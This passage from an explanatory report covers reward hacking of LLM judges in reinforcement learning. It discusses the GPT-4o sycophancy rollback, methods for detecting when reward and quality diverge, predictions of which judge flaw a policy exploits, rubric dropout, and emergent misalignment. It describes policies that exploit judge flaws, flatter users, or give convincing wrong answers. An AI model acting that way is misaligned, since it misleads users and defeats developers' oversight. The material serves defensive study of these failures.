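| Short factual answers | Only about 9% of the effect of accepted wrong answers carried over to new questions | Tentative: one study |

Whether medicine or science fared worse depends on the measure. The weak judge gave more undeserved credit in science, but overall quality fell further in medicine. The table omits code quality because nobody trained a policy against the code-quality judge and most of the reference ratings for code quality came from a model.

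The position of mathematics in this ranking could change the most. Zhou's results with the policy's reasoning suppressed would put it near the top, but the gap was much smaller when the policy reasoned normally. Mathematics ranks below medicine here because a capable judge can solve a math problem and compare answers, but has no single answer to check medical advice against.

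## Can developers notice the divergence and stop in time?

When a judge's verdicts drift from the truth, the damage depends on how soon somebody notices. A developer who catches the drift early can return to an earlier version of the model and loses only some computing time. If nobody catches it, the model goes into a product and its users get convincing wrong answers. The reward usually keeps rising during the drift, so developers can't rely on it to detect the problem.

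### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one such failure in a product, though it involved flattery rather than wrong answers. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

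OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

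OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

The trial with users could not have helped much, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used. A model trained to earn good ratings will probably earn them in a trial too, even if its answers haven't improved.

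OpenAI watched early use for two days and decided by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, whereas a judge of correctness is meant to assess only whether the answer is right. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how often such judges reward mistakes. It does show that a leading developer can miss a divergence that some of its own testers had partly sensed. Flattery is easier to spot than a subtle error because readers need no expertise to recognize it.

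### Checking with a stronger judge

The most direct safeguard is a measurement that training can't influence. In mathematics, developers can hide an answer key from the judge and use it to check the model's answers. Without a key, they can ask a stronger judge to regrade some of the answers.

Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to regrade answers from a policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores. In medicine, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. A developer watching both scores would know roughly when to stop. But Claude cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, too much to grade every answer in training. Mahmoud and colleagues also give cost as one reason developers still train with weak judges. And a company training its most capable model may not have a stronger judge to use.

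The checks also have to be frequent. In one of the planted-bias experiments by Wang and colleagues, the judge gave a bonus for a stock closing phrase that invited further questions. The share of high-scoring answers with this phrase rose from 20% to 60% in just 18 steps, so a check every 20 steps could have missed the whole rise. A rewarded format that was hard for the policy to produce spread more slowly, taking 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

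### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues developed a warning signal that needs no second judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each check, they showed the policy the rubric and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the policy found those answers with the rubric in its prompt and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

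If the average is −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4. A gap closer to zero means the policy's ordinary answers have become more like the ones it writes when it can see the rubric.

Those answers make a good target because the model wrote much better answers when it could read the rubric. Before training, the panel of stronger judges gave these answers 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, and no trained version scored as high without the rubric. The gap should therefore shrink while the policy learns what the rubric requires, and stop shrinking once the policy is mostly learning to exploit the judge.

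In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. Two measures that both improve early in training will correlate fairly well anyway, so the timing is more convincing. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the training reward peaked only at or near the end of training, after the panel's score had started to fall.

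However, stopping at the right time didn't improve scores much in these runs. Across three sizes of policy trained on medical questions with the weak judge, stopping when the gap was smallest gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the score at the ideal stopping point. Choosing the version with the highest training reward gave a score 0.45% to 1.81% below it. The late decline on HealthBench, described earlier, was more serious.

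Calculating the gap requires a rubric, but no answer key or stronger judge. However, the gap can't reveal faults in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers. The method also assumes that reading the rubric helps the policy write a better answer. That is likely when the rubric lists the facts to include. A rubric that only requires a valid proof wouldn't help a policy that can't find one, so the gap would probably be of little use on the hardest problems.

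### Looking for exploitation in the training records

Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, the test bed for their planted-bias experiments, partly to find out whether a detector could spot reward hacking in the records of a training run. Because they had added the bias themselves, they could subtract the bonus and see when exploitation began. They defined the start as the point where the bonus had raised the average reward by about 0.1 and the planted feature appeared in at least 15% to 30% of high-scoring answers.

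The detectors did not have access to the score without the bonus. The simplest, a fixed monitor, read three answers and the policy's reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and assessed each step separately. The researchers also built an agent that chose which answers to read, ran its own statistics and compared early answers with later ones. The table covers the six runs in which the policy exploited the bias.

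| Detector | Runs flagged | Average error in dating the start | Approximate cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built agent, using Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 20 steps | $0.05 |
| General coding agent, using Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 46 steps | $1.56 |
| General coding agent, using Claude Haiku | 6 of 6 | 70 steps | $0.46 |
| Fixed monitor, using Qwen3.5-plus | 3 of 6 | 72 steps, in the runs it flagged | Less than $0.01 |

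These are good results for the price, but the agents worked from the records of finished runs. A habit is easy to see when the final answers are full of it, but a developer halfway through training doesn't have those answers yet. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can help a developer decide which earlier version to keep. It is less clear whether an agent would detect a problem in time to stop a run. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often the detectors flag a healthy run, although they could have tested this on the two runs without exploitation.

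The purpose-built agent could misidentify the cause even when it got the timing right. In the run where the judge rewarded friendly closing remarks, the agent identified when the problem started to within seven steps but described it as padding with commentary about the answer. A developer who penalized that commentary might not have fixed the real flaw.

This approach needs no answer key, but it may need a model stronger than the judge. The judge had 27 billion parameters, while the only version of the purpose-built agent whose size is public used a model with 397 billion. The planted features were also easy to count, whereas convincing wrong answers may share no phrase or format. The detector would then have to recognize that the answers are wrong, which the judge had already failed to do.

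### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Ideally, developers would find a judge's dangerous flaws before training. Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found no clear predictor of when exploitation would begin. In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues had more success with a narrower question, which was whether they could predict which of a judge's known flaws a policy would exploit first. They calculated each pattern's exposure, the number of times per training step that it would earn a reward at the start:

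exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for it

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers in each training step. A trick that appears in one answer in 1,000 and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.2 times per step. A trick that appears in one answer in 50 and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. The more common trick should spread first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

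Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, including a lone brace, unsupported claims of correctness and text posing as a system message. For each, they measured how often the judge wrongly accepted it and how often the policy produced it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which combines the two rates. The judge's rate alone would have predicted the right pattern in six of those runs, and the policy's rate alone in two. The researchers also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In nine, they named the right pattern and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps.

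Fixing a single flaw helped very little. In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different one, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. The researchers had planted many other exploitable patterns, so an ordinary policy might take longer to find another.

Problem difficulty also mattered. Among runs with planted patterns, exploitation occurred in 12 of 21 on hard problems and none of 12 on easy ones. GRPO reinforced an accepted trick about 2.6 times as strongly on the hard problems, as expected from its arithmetic.

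The starting rates are reassuring for crude tricks. Before the planting, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers matched any of the patterns. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded only about 0.03 such answers per step, roughly 70 times fewer than for any pattern that a policy exploited first. But policies write plausible mistakes far more often than empty strings, and Lyu and colleagues did not test the formula on plausible mistakes.

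An empty answer is always wrong, so a developer doesn't need an answer key to measure how often a judge accepts one. To measure how often the judge accepts plausible mistakes, the developer needs a key or a better judge. The developer also has to know which patterns to look for.

### Changing which criteria count

A model can exploit a rubric more easily when the same criteria earn rewards at every training step. For instance, a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary will satisfy "well organized" on every prompt, whatever the summary contains. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step. The rewards for all answers to the same prompt use the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

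For an 8-billion-parameter policy, dropping half the criteria during training raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores were only slightly higher with dropout, so the main benefit was a smaller decline afterward. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it.

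The medical improvement could be chance. When the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice on medical questions with half the criteria dropped, it scored 26.2% and 23.1% late in training. Without dropout, it scored 23.2%. The seven-point gain in science is more likely to be real because it is more than twice the difference between the two dropout runs, although it also comes from one run per setting.

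Rubrics often contain several criteria that cover nearly the same thing. If three such criteria are each dropped independently half the time, all three will be missing only one time in eight. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their six main comparisons. The 2.8-point gain came from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, but in an earlier pair of runs with that model, dropping criteria independently worked better.

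Dropout is attractive for hard tasks because it requires neither an answer key nor a stronger judge. But it only slows the decline, and a developer without some other measure of quality still wouldn't know when to stop training. It also can't add a penalty for false claims if the judge's instructions lack one, and it doesn't help when the judge is told to assess only whether an answer is correct.

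### Could the habit spread?

A divergence that nobody catches might also affect how a model behaves on other tasks, but in the experiment by Jose and Stastny described earlier, the model was plainly cheating, for example by ending a program before any test ran. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied something closer to convincing wrong answers, by rewarding versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for giving incorrect advice. In their private reasoning, these models mentioned personas other than ChatGPT, such as "AntiGPT", on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice. However, they were rewarded specifically for being wrong. A model trained to satisfy a judge is rewarded for answers that look right, so it may give wrong ones without any intent to mislead. Neither study tested whether such unintended mistakes also lead to wider misbehavior.

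### What developers say about monitoring

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if trials with users went well. Previously, it had used its measures of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

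These commitments, made in May 2025, concern models that are nearly ready for release. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts describes a check that would stop a training run when reward and quality diverge. Other developers have also published little that would help outsiders judge the risk. Agnihotri and Kapoor noted that the developers they reviewed don't report whether their judges' scores are calibrated.

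OpenAI acknowledges that its tests won't catch every problem and expects real-world use to reveal some of the rest. Flattery took only a few days to notice. Convincing wrong answers could take much longer, because a user who believes one has no reason to complain and may give it a thumbs-up.
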